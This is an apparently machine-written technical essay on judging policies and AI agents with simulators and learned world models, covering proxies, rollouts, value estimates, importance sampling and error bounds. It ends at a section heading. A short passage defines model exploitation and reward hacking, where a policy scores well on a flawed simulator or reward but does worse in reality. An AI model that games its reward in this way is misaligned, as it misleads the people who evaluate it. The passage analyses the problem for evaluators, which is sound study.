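# Simulated Futures and Learned World Models as Judges of Long-Run Consequences

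## Judging an action before its consequences arrive

A simulator is any program that predicts, step by step, what will follow from an action. AI researchers use simulators to judge agents (programs that choose actions to pursue a goal) when the results that matter come too late or cost too much to observe. They run the agent's actions in the simulator and score the predicted outcome. Some simulators consist of equations that experts wrote. Others, called world models, are neural networks that have learned from recorded data how the world changes.

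People sometimes have to decide whether to keep a policy or an AI agent before they can observe its long-run effects. The effect of this spring's fishing quota on the fish stock will take years to appear. A new rule for ranking posts on a social network may raise activity this month but drive people away over the next two years. An AI agent running a shop can look successful until the shop runs out of cash.

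### Wait, use a proxy, or simulate

The simplest way to judge an action by its consequences is to wait for them. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in its San Francisco office for about a month, then looked at how the business had gone. Because the store had real customers, nobody had to model them.

Waiting to see an action's consequences gives the best evidence, but it is slow. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected what experts from 15 online platforms know about the problem. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 randomised experiments a year, most of them lasting between three days and three months, while the companies care about results over quarters and years. A few do run longer experiments, such as one by Facebook on notifications that lasted more than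 a year. But a long experiment withholds the better version of a product from some users, and outside software, waiting can do much more harm. Argentine hake stocks fell markedly between 1986 and 2014, while catches came down only in proportion. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, interpret this as a sign of overfishing, which means the evidence against the quotas was the decline in the stocks.

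An early proxy shortens the wait. It is something measurable now that tends to move with the eventual outcome, as a week of clicks might stand in for daily use six months later. Statisticians often combine several proxies into a surrogate index, a prediction of the late outcome from early measurements. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out what the standard version assumes:

- No hidden factor influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Random assignment takes care of this.
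- Once the proxies and the subjects' starting characteristics are known, the treatment carries no further information about the late outcome. A treatment with a slow side effect that no proxy picks up breaks this condition.
- The link between proxies and outcome is the same in the new experiment as in the older data that supplied it.

Proxies often work well enough for decisions even where these conditions look doubtful. In 200 Netflix experiments that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time, though two months is still not very long. Most of the experts thought outright reversals were rare, but they also agreed that there is little systematic public evidence. The known reversals cluster in a few areas, including content quality. Facebook switched off several quality terms in its ranking, including the one against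 clickbait, for a random group of users. The group was more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

A proxy also gets worse when somebody starts to optimise it. One workshop participant described a team that notices that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers waited 18 months for the true revenue from a company's subscribers and compared policies for choosing whom to target. The policy fitted directly to the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat what the company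 was already doing. A policy fitted to a surrogate index did better, although the comparison with a policy fitted to the true outcome was imprecise.

Simulation lets people judge an action without waiting for its consequences or for an early signal from it. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) evaluates catch rules this way, since it could not try out several rules for 30 years each in the same ocean. For South Atlantic albacore, ICCAT's *Other Species MSE* sets two objectives over a 30-year projection. The stock must have at least a 60% probability of staying in the healthy zone of the standard status chart, and at most a 15% probability of ever falling below a safety limit. AI developers do something similar on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine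 business for a year, handling stock, prices and difficult suppliers. The agent's score is the average of five one-year runs. Andon Labs was also Anthropic's partner in the office shop, where an AI agent did much the same job in a real office.

A judgment based on simulation is only as reliable as the simulator. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments, and the same reasoning applies to a simulator's long-range forecasts. ICCAT has one way of handling this limitation for bluefin tuna. It adopted a catch rule based on simulations in 2022 and, a year later, a protocol for detecting when the real stock or fishery enters a condition that the simulations had not treated as plausible. According to ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2026), its scientists could not agree in 2025 on whether new genetic estimates of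 the stock indicated such a condition.

### The basic terms, in one small fishery

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. An invented example of a small fishery is enough to explain them.

The *state* is the simulator's description of the world at one moment. Here it is a single number, the tonnes of fish in the water at the start of the season. Each year the manager takes an *action*, the catch. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes, such as "catch 50 tonnes every year" or "catch half of whatever is there". The *transition model* gives the probabilities of the next state after an action. In this fishery it is unrealistically simple, because the stock is certain to return to 100 tonnes by the next season, however few fish the fleet leaves behind.

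In a simulated run, the stock starts at 100 tonnes, the policy takes 50, and the transition model predicts a stock of 100 the next year. That predicted 100 is then the input for the year after. A run in which each predicted state is the input for the next prediction is a *rollout*, and the number of steps it covers is its *horizon*. Each step has a *reward*, here the tonnes landed. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the run, so ten years at 50 tonnes give a return of 500.

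Ten years is an arbitrary place to stop, but without a stopping point the sum is infinite. The usual way out is a *discount factor*, a number γ below 1 that shrinks each reward according to its delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the first year's catch counts as 50 tonnes, the second as 45, the third as 40.5, and so on. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that a constant reward R that continues forever adds up to R/(1−γ), which here is 50/0.1, or 500 tonnes. This matches the ten-year total because of the choice of γ. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps ahead that still count, and for γ = 0.9 it is ten. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it plays the same part in performance bounds as a fixed horizon does. But the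 two are not interchangeable, because the first ten years supply only about 326 of the discounted 500 tonnes, and the rest comes from later years that the ten-year sum leaves out.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that γ can also be read as if the process had a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step. On this reading, the fishery with γ = 0.9 has a one-in-ten chance of closing for good each year. The overview also gives the example of an agent that acts every tenth of a second, for which γ = 0.95 corresponds to an effective horizon of only two seconds. Extending that horizon to a year would require a γ of about 0.999999997.

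The discount factor γ can determine which action an agent chooses. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of two branches gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². The return is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. The agent takes this branch at intermediate values of γ and the other at very small and very large values, because a small γ shrinks the delayed gain and a large one lets the later loss nearly cancel it. A better simulator would not help, because both branches are already predicted perfectly and people still have to decide how much the later years should count.

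The last term is *value*, the average return that a policy would earn. Nothing in the fishery example happens by chance, so every rollout of a policy is identical and the policy's value equals its return. If each year had a one-in-five chance of storms that halved the catch, ten-year runs would differ, and the value of the 50-tonne policy over ten years would be 450.

### Equations, world models and language models

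In a hand-built simulator, people write the transition rules. Examples include fishery models, physics engines for robots and the simulated market around a vending machine. Such a program can be wrong because its writers left something out or guessed badly, but they can at least read its assumptions. Many of these simulators also contain numbers fitted to data, so the boundary between them and learned simulators is a matter of degree. ICCAT's bluefin models, for instance, draw on electronic tags, genetics and the chemistry of fish ear bones.

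A world model learns its transition rule from data. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the narrow definition from reinforcement learning, a learned transition function plus a learned reward predictor. It traces the idea's revival to work by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by a neural network. The Dreamer series of agents extended this to many tasks. DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict only what planning needs, such as rewards, instead of modeling its surroundings in full. It reached superhuman play in several games without access to their rules.

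Many recent world models for robots predict video. According to Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a world model's predictions must change with the robot's actions in a way that helps someone choose between those actions, so continuing a clip convincingly is not enough. Under their definition, the state can be an image, a compressed internal code, or a list of symbolic facts such as which object rests on which.

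A language model can also serve as a simulator. The user describes a situation and an action in words and asks what happens next, so the state is a passage of text. Zidan and colleagues count language-only systems as world models, but it is useful to distinguish a general language model, which has learned mostly from what people wrote about the world, from a robot's world model, which has learned from records of actions and what followed them. The language model can therefore offer an answer on almost anything, including how a customer or a parliament would react, even where there are no equations or action logs.

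### From ranking a few policies to training inside the model

People put simulators to three main uses, and these differ in how hard they lean on the simulator.

The least demanding use of a simulator is to compare finished policies. ICCAT's scientists began with seven candidate catch rules for bluefin and sent two to the Commission for the final choice. Robot researchers make similar comparisons with learned models because real trials are slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe. WorldEval, a system described by Hou and colleagues, ranks different robot policies, and successive versions of one policy, entirely inside a learned world model. The simulator only has to put a handful of candidates in the right order, and the people who designed them usually had some independent reason to think them sensible.

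A simulator can also help choose the next action. The agent imagines many possible sequences of actions, scores each one, carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* uses the broader name decision-time planning. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the length of the plan. With ten possible quotas a year, a ten-year fishing plan has ten billion variants, and the search returns the highest-scoring one it examines. If that plan is a poor choice, fresh observations limit the damage because each new plan starts from a real state.

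Training a policy inside the simulator is the most demanding use of it, because all or most of the agent's experience consists of rollouts, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy toward whatever scores well. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained a neural network this way to set fishing quotas in a hand-built model simple enough for mathematicians to have worked out the best policy. Over 100 simulated runs, the network's total reward was indistinguishable from the optimum. Its quotas differed most from the optimal ones at large stock sizes, which the simulation rarely reached. These results show that the method can find good policies for the model, but not how well the model represents a real fishery. For the Argentine hake, the trained network would have set much lower quotas in most years and eventually closed the fishery, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody can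 know whether the stock would have recovered.

From one use to the next, the simulator has to judge more alternatives and the search pushes harder toward high scores. Each alternative is another chance for a mistaken prediction to determine which one is chosen. The search can also reach situations unlike any in the data. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* warns of this problem when people first learn a model and then plan with it. It notes that the policy may query the model about states for which nobody has collected data, get unreliable predictions, and learn the wrong thing from them.

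### Wrong forecast or wrong score

In a simulated verdict, the simulator predicts an outcome and a *scoring function* turns that outcome into a number. Either can be wrong even when the other is right. The scoring function may be a formula (such as "add up the tonnes"), a learned reward model, an AI judge or a person.

Suppose the model predicts that the fish stock will regrow to 100 tonnes, but it regrows to only 60. Because the forecast is wrong, a policy that relies on the extra 40 tonnes will get credit for fish that nobody can catch. Now suppose the model predicts every year's stock correctly, but the score stops at year ten and gives no credit for fish still in the water. A policy that catches all the remaining fish in the final season then scores best, even though the model correctly predicts that none will be left.

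*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines *model exploitation* and *reward hacking* in the same form. Two transition models are exploitable if, with the reward held fixed, they rank some pair of policies by value in opposite order. If one model is a simulator and the other is reality, choosing between those policies by simulated value means choosing the worse one. In reward hacking, the transitions are held fixed, and the reward function in use and the one people really care about rank two policies in opposite order. Both definitions concern the ranking of policies, so a simulator that overstated every policy's value by a tenth would still lead to the right choice.

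Finding a wrong forecast takes different evidence from finding a wrong score. Surveys of the fish stock will eventually expose a wrong growth rate, but no amount of fish data will show that the score should have counted the fish left in the sea, because the forecast and the data agree on that point. The two faults can be hard to tell apart when a single neural network predicts both the next state and the reward, as in many world models. Researchers can separate them by taking the same actions in the real environment (in many experiments itself a game or a physics engine) and checking whether the predicted states occurred, before asking whether those states were desirable.

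## How a simulated future is turned into a score

Scoring a policy in a simulator comes down to repeating a short cycle. Suppose a robot arm has to close a drawer, and a world model that predicts video takes the place of the real arm. An evaluation program then goes through these steps:

1. It loads a starting state, here a camera image of the open drawer, along with the instruction.
2. The policy chooses an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres forward.
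3. The transition model predicts the next state, in this case the next image. If several outcomes are possible, the program draws one at random according to their predicted probabilities.
4. The scoring function gives a reward. For a task like this it usually waits until the end of the run, then gives 1 for a closed drawer and 0 for anything else.
5. The predicted image becomes the current state, and the cycle starts again at step 2.

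The program stops when the rollout reaches its horizon. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a world model, evaluates them on rollouts of up to 40 steps.

### Averaging over many rollouts

A single rollout is weak evidence, since a policy that fails half the time still succeeds in every second run. The program therefore runs N rollouts and averages their returns, which gives the *Monte Carlo estimate* of the policy's value:

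V̂ = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

Each G is the return of one rollout. When every return is 1 or 0, the estimate is simply the success rate.

The estimate still contains chance error. If the true success rate in the simulator is p, the typical size of this error over N rollouts, called the standard error, is √(p(1−p)/N). For a policy that succeeds half the time, 50 rollouts give √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 64%. The difference between two such policies, each measured over 50 rollouts, has a larger standard error of 10 points. A single policy's standard error shrinks with the square root of N, so reducing it from 7 points to 0.7 takes 5,000 rollouts. That would take weeks on a real robot, but in a simulator it may only take more computer time.

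More rollouts don't reduce the simulator's bias. If the predicted drawers slide too easily, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time on the real arm might succeed 60% of the time in the model. Fifty rollouts will give roughly 60%, with a standard error of 7 points, so the true figure of 50% remains plausible. Five thousand rollouts will also give about 60%, but with a standard error of under one point, which would wrongly rule out the true figure.

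Measuring the simulator's bias requires real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes SureSim, a method in which researchers run the policy in randomly chosen test situations, both in reality and in the simulator. They then take the average difference between the paired results, which the paper calls the rectifier, and use it to correct the average from a much larger set of simulated runs. If the policy succeeds in 50% of the paired trials in reality and 60% in simulation, the correction is minus 10 percentage points. The correction has its own chance error, which depends on the number of real trials and can't be reduced by adding simulated runs. A few pairs are enough only if the simulated and real results usually match on individual trials.

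### Cutting the rollout short

Forty steps are enough for a drawer, but many tasks last thousands of steps, and each extra step costs computation and gives prediction errors another chance to build up. The usual compromise is to stop after H steps and add a learned estimate, v, of the value still to come from the last predicted state:

G ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·v(s_H)

In the small fishery with a catch of 50 tonnes and γ = 0.9, ten simulated years supplied about 326 of the 500 discounted tonnes. If v correctly puts the value from year eleven onward at 500 tonnes, discounting reduces this to 174 and the total is 500, as it should be. But if the government will close the fishery after year ten, the true total is 326, and nothing in the ten simulated years would show that v is wrong.

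The estimate v normally comes from a neural network called a critic. It learns by comparing its prediction for one state with the rewards that followed plus its prediction for a later state. This lets information about a distant reward pass backward through many short stretches of experience, none of which has to cover the whole delay.

Adding an estimate of the rewards that come after the rollout helps a great deal in practice. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first Dreamer agent and tested it on 20 control tasks, with a physics engine as the real environment. It compared Dreamer with a version that counted only the rewards inside the rollout and with PlaNet, an earlier agent that plans at every step and also ignores later rewards. With rollouts of 20 steps, Dreamer did better than both on 16 tasks and tied on the other four. The two agents without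 a value estimate succeeded only on tasks where quick reactions suffice, such as walking.

But the value estimate can supply most of the score. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, predicts 16 steps ahead and uses γ = 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. If the reward is the same at every step, the 16 predicted steps contribute only about 5% of the discounted total, and the critic's value estimate supplies the other 95%.

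For late consequences, the critic has the same weakness as early proxies. Like a surrogate index, it relies on early signs of those consequences being visible when the rollout stops, and on those signs predicting the same outcomes as they did in the training data. In a case like Facebook's clickbait experiment, a simulator might perfectly predict the first month's rise in activity. But a critic trained only on users who never saw much clickbait for long would score the rise favorably and miss the later decline.

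Replacing the rest of a rollout with a value estimate causes a further problem when the policy changes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a learned transition model can evaluate other policies, whereas a value function is tied to the policy that produced its data. Cutting a rollout short therefore loses part of the simulator's advantage. A critic trained on the old policy's experience estimates what would happen if the old policy took over at step H, which may be very different from what the new policy would do. Evaluators could at least report the predicted rewards and the value estimate separately, so that readers can see how much of a score comes from each.

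### Planning by rollout

In model predictive control, the agent scores the simulated futures of many candidate plans before each action, then executes only the start of the best plan.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) illustrates how much computation planning can take. The planner in TD-MPC2, an existing agent for simulated control tasks, considers 512 candidate sequences of three steps each and improves them over six rounds, which takes 9,216 evaluations of the world model before every action. Dream-MPC's planner starts from only five sequences, proposed by a trained policy, and adjusts each once in the direction that raises its predicted score. This takes 15 evaluations, and on 24 simulated control tasks it could outperform the larger search. Because both planners simulate only three steps, they depend heavily on the value estimate at the end, and Spieler and Behnke cite evidence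 that TD-MPC2's estimates are too high.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which organises its search as a tree. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not examined yet. The network estimates that position's value. The program then adds the predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value at its end, and uses the total to update the average score of every move on the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. In training, its model predicts only five steps ahead at a time.

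Go has no rewards before the game ends, so the score of a line of play is the value estimate alone until the search reaches the end. This works well partly because MuZero learns its values for board games from the final results of complete games. The slow problems that simulation is supposed to help with lack such final results.

Whether a longer search helps also depends on the model. In Go, MuZero learned with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, yet it played as well as an agent with a perfect model of the rules even when both searched for ten seconds. Across 57 Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and much longer searches made the results slightly worse. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this is probably because the Atari model was less accurate than the Go model.

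### Training in imagination

An agent that plans must search again at every decision. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, the Dreamer agents grew out of PlaNet but replaced its planning with a policy trained on imagined rollouts. After training, the agents choose actions without searching.

DreamerV3 alternates between real and imagined experience. The agent acts in the real environment, usually a game or a physics engine, and stores what happens. The world model learns from these records to predict the next state as a compressed code, the reward, and whether the run ends. Imagined rollouts then start from recorded states, with the policy choosing actions and the model predicting their results. The learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to a better imagined return than the critic predicted, and less likely if the return was worse. The improved policy then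 collects new data in the real environment, which can be used to correct the model's errors.

The Dreamer agents score each rollout as if it stopped after one step, after two, and so on up to the full length, then take an average weighted by a setting called λ. The first Dreamer used 15-step rollouts and λ = 0.95, so the full-length score from a rollout's first state received about 49% of the weight. A later cut-off makes the score depend less on the critic and its biases but more on a chain of uncertain predictions.

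Dreamer 4 no longer interacted with the real environment during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play in the video game Minecraft. When tested in 1,000 hour-long sessions of the actual game, it obtained a diamond in 0.7% of them, which no agent had done before from recorded data alone. Imagination training raised the success rate for an earlier milestone, the iron pickaxe, from 17% to 29%.

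Dreamer 4 discounts future rewards by γ = 0.997 per action at 20 actions per second, so its effective horizon is about 17 seconds. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get a diamond, and a reward that far away would have a weight of less than 10⁻³¹. Getting diamonds therefore doesn't prove that a world model can judge consequences 24,000 steps away. The paper gives no length for the imagined rollouts, but the model's memory covers only 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds.

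The researchers bridged the gap with a list of 20 intermediate tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace, each with its own reward. During the test, a fixed sequence of prompts led the agent from one task to the next. The result shows that short-range scores can lead to long-range success when people already know which steps to take. For many long-run consequences, nobody has such a list, and Hafner and colleagues leave discovering goals automatically to future work.

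### Four ways to score an outcome

All of these methods need a scoring function, and which one to use depends partly on what the simulator outputs. A formula is simplest when the simulator outputs meaningful numbers, such as tonnes of fish or the position of a drawer. *WorldGym* (2025) notes that conventional software simulators can easily compute success from the relative locations of objects. A video model outputs only pixels, so it provides no drawer position to put into a formula.

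One alternative is a learned reward model, a network that predicts the reward from the state. Dreamer 4's reward model learned from game events logged during human play, such as a player picking up an item. Such a network is fast enough to score every step of every rollout, but it can be badly wrong about states it was not trained on. In DreamerV3, the reward predictor and critic both start by predicting zero, because freshly initialised ones could predict large rewards for no reason and delay learning.

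Training data affects the forecast as well as the score. To give Dreamer 4 more examples of success, its developers drew half of the training clips from moments when a player completed a task. They did not train the transition model on these extra clips, because it might then have predicted success too often.

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can judge a video without training on the task. WorldGym picks frames from the imagined video, passes them to OpenAI's GPT-4o with a description of the task, and asks whether the robot succeeded. The verdicts vary between attempts, so World-Gymnast collects five per rollout and takes the majority. If each verdict had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. But five verdicts from one model on one video are unlikely to be independent. For example, if the gripper hides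 the drawer in the last frame, the judge may make the same mistake all five times.

People can also score simulated futures, as ICCAT's Commission did when it chose the catch rule for bluefin tuna. They can notice bad outcomes that nobody thought to include in a formula. But people score slowly, while even the first Dreamer could generate thousands of rollouts in parallel. People can therefore compare a few finished policies, but for training they usually have to write the formula or label examples for a reward model to learn from.

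### Reweighting real runs instead

Evaluators who already have records of real runs can sometimes do without a simulator. *Importance sampling* estimates how a new policy would have done from runs that an old policy produced, by giving more weight to the runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. As *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) sets out, the weight of a run is a product with one ratio for each step:

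w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_H|s_H) / π_old(a_H|s_H)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. Multiplying each run's real return by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of the new policy's value. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) stress in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that this estimate is unbiased and still works when the records show only part of the true state. The method uses no predictive model that a policy could exploit, though the reward can still be the wrong one.

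The difficulty comes from multiplying the ratios across steps. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new policy always takes the first. Each step where the old policy took the first action multiplies the run's weight by 1/0.5 = 2, and any step where it took the second makes the weight zero. After 20 steps, only about one run in a million matches the new policy throughout, and each such run has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million.

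With 10,000 recorded runs, there is a 99% chance that none matches, which makes the estimated success rate zero. If exactly one matches and it is a success, the estimate is about 10,500%. The method is unbiased only in the sense that these estimates average out to the true success rate over many repetitions. For a policy that succeeds half the time, reducing the standard error to 7 percentage points would take about 105 million recorded runs. Fifty rollouts in a simulator give the same precision, but with the simulator's bias.

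This example is extreme, but the growth is typical. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill proved in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the basic method grows exponentially with the horizon. They also studied two refinements. One leaves later actions out of the weight for an earlier reward, since later actions cannot have affected that reward. The other replaces the product with a single ratio that compares how often the two policies reach a given state and action at a given time. Under some conditions, the variance of these refinements grows only with the square of the horizon. But Liu and colleagues also constructed two-step problems in which the refinements increased the variance. Their analysis also takes the ratio of visits as known, whereas an evaluator would have to estimate it.

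Guo and colleagues reduced the number of ratios instead. If both policies choose among the same multi-step routines, such as "drive to the station", the weight needs only one ratio per routine, not one per step. With five-step routines and a ratio of 2 per choice, a 20-step run has a weight of 16 instead of about a million. In a simulated taxi task, this cut the error about tenfold. The approach requires the two policies to share routines, which a completely new agent may not do.

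Other estimators combine importance sampling with a model, aiming for the low bias of the first and the low variance of the second. According to Guo and colleagues, at long horizons these hybrids either keep the high variance or rely entirely on the model. Importance sampling also requires that the old policy sometimes took the actions in question, and that the records run long enough to include their consequences. If an effect takes two years to appear, there must already be two years of data from runs in which it could have occurred. Because of these requirements, evaluators tend to turn to models as the horizon grows, even when they have no good estimate of the model's bias.

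## How small prediction errors grow over a long rollout

Suppose a herd of 100 animals grows by 5% a year, and a model uses a growth rate of 6%. After one year the model predicts 106 animals instead of 105, which is less than 1% too many. After fifty years it predicts 1,842 instead of 1,147, which is 61% too many. The error compounds because the model overestimates growth every year and starts each new prediction from the last one, which was already too high.

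A common accuracy test would miss this. If researchers gave the model the true size of the herd each year and had it predict only the next year's, its error, called the *one-step error*, would be below 1% in all fifty years. In a rollout, the model receives its own predictions as inputs, so the error can grow from step to step, which researchers call *compounding error*.

### A limit on how fast errors grow

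How fast errors grow depends on both the model and the real system. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, derive an upper limit on this growth from two numbers, ε and L. The first, ε, is the model's largest one-step error along the rollout. The second, L, describes how strongly the real system amplifies differences between states. If two states are a distance d apart and the agent takes the same action in both, the next states are at most L × d apart.

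Let e_k be the distance between the predicted and the true state after k steps. It starts at zero, because the rollout begins in a true state. At every further step the model makes a new mistake of at most ε. It also starts from a state that is already wrong by e_k, and even a perfect model would turn that into an error of up to L × e_k. Therefore:

e_(k+1) ≤ ε + L·e_k

After one step the error is at most ε, after two steps at most ε + Lε, and after k steps:

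e_k ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

If a robot arm's model has a one-step error ε of 0.01 metres and L = 0.9, the limit on the error after 100 steps is just under 0.1 metres, and longer rollouts would barely raise it. With L = 1, the errors add up to a limit of 1 metre. With L = 1.1, the limit is about 1,378 metres, which is too large to help predict where the arm will be. Halving ε doubles the number of steps before the limit reaches a given size if L = 1, but adds only about seven steps if L = 1.1.

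The small fishery has L = 0. Its stock returns to 100 tonnes whatever the fleet leaves behind, so earlier prediction errors disappear after one season. A cooling cup of coffee has L below 1, because cups that start at different temperatures all end up at room temperature. The growing herd has L = 1.05. A pencil standing on its tip has a much larger L, because it can fall to opposite sides from two almost identical starting positions.

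The formula gives a worst case, and real errors often partly cancel. It also assumes that the system is deterministic and that the same actions are taken in the model and in reality. Luo and colleagues credit Kavosh Asadi and others (2018) with a version for random transitions. A policy that reacts to what it observes can increase the error by taking a different action in a mispredicted state, or reduce it by steering back toward the intended path. The condition on ε is the hardest to check, because the one-step error has to stay small in the states that the model predicts, and some of those may never have occurred in any recorded data.

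### From wrong states to wrong scores

A mispredicted state only matters to a judge if it changes the score. The standard result on this is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ·ε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

Here V is a policy's true value and V̂ is its value in the simulator. ε_R is the largest error in any single reward. To get ε_T, we add up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state, then take the largest total over all starting points. If a drawer sticks 2% of the time and the model predicts 3%, both "sticks" and "opens" are off by one percentage point, so the total is 0.02. Half of that, 0.01, is the amount of probability the model misplaces.

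An error in a predicted reward affects only one step. About 1/(1−γ) steps count, a number called the effective horizon, so the effect of reward errors grows in proportion to it. An error in a predicted transition can affect every later step, because the rollout continues from the wrong state, and the value of the rest of the run could then be anywhere from zero to the maximum of 1/(1−γ). Such an error can happen at any of the roughly 1/(1−γ) steps that count, so the possible damage from transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon. Making the horizon ten times longer multiplies that damage by about a hundred.

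Lobel and Parr noticed that the usual proof counts some of this damage more than once. It lets the model misplace another 1% of probability at every step, without allowing for the fact that a run which has already gone wrong cannot go wrong afresh. After enough steps the proof has misplaced more than 100% of the probability. They tracked the overlap between the true and the predicted distributions instead. If the model misplaces a share ε_T/2 per step, at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t of the probability still agrees after t steps, which is 37% after 100 steps at 1% per step. This leads to a tighter limit:

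|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

The table compares the two limits for a model that predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. The last two columns give the possible error as a share of the largest value any policy could have.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 50% |
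| 0.997 | 333 | 332% | 77% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999% | 91% |

An error above 100% is impossible, so the original lemma gives no information in the last two rows. The tighter lemma's bound is always below 100%, but at DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 it still allows an error of 77%.

Nobody can improve on this limit without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr also constructed a case that reaches it exactly. In fishery terms, suppose a fleet lands 50 tonnes a year for ever, and γ is 0.99. The true value is 5,000 tonnes. A model that wrongly includes a 1% chance each year of permanent closure puts it at about 2,513 tonnes, because the false risk acts like a smaller discount factor. If the closure risk is real and the model leaves it out, the error is just as large in the other direction, and the policy looks about twice as good as it is. Very few fisheries have long enough records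 to tell an annual risk of 1% from none.

If someone uses the simulator to pick a policy, the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by up to twice the error limit, since the simulator may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one.

These results are hard to apply because they use the largest transition error over all states and actions, which nobody can measure in a complicated system. Luo and colleagues give a second version that instead uses the average error over recorded data, plus a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. It multiplies both terms by the square of the effective horizon. High accuracy on the recorded data is therefore reassuring only for a policy that behaves much like the one that collected it.

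### Reward errors and transition errors

Agents such as Dreamer learn the rewards as well as the transitions, and the two kinds of error don't respond alike to more data or to a longer horizon. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate them for systems without chance events:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_rew/(1−γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1+L_π) / [(1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π))]

ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest errors in the predicted reward and next state. As before, L_f describes how strongly the system amplifies differences. L_r and L_π describe how sharply the reward and the policy's actions change between nearby states.

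For example, when γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.1, each unit of reward error adds 10 to the limit. A unit of transition error adds about 20 if L_f is 0.5 and about 91 if L_f is 0.9. The formula requires γL_f(1+L_π) to be below 1, so it no longer applies if L_f is 1.1. At γ = 0.997, L_f(1+L_π) must stay below about 1.003. Over long horizons, the formula therefore covers almost no system that amplifies differences, and Timor and colleagues leave those cases to future work.

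They checked the limit on 525 artificial control problems, and it held in all of them. In a few, the actual error came within 0.1% of the limit. But the limit was typically 29 times the actual error in one family of problems and 286 times in the other. A developer can use such a formula to see what makes errors worse, but not to forecast how wrong a particular simulated score will be.

The same researchers measured how quickly each error shrinks as the training data grows, again in an artificial control problem. Ten times as much data cut the squared reward error by about 89%, but the squared transition error by only about 22%. This difference is plausible because the reward is one number and the next state is many, but the figures would differ in other systems. The result suggests that collecting more examples of rewards will often be the wrong way to fix a learned simulator that misjudges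 the distant future.

### How much of the blame belongs to rolling forward

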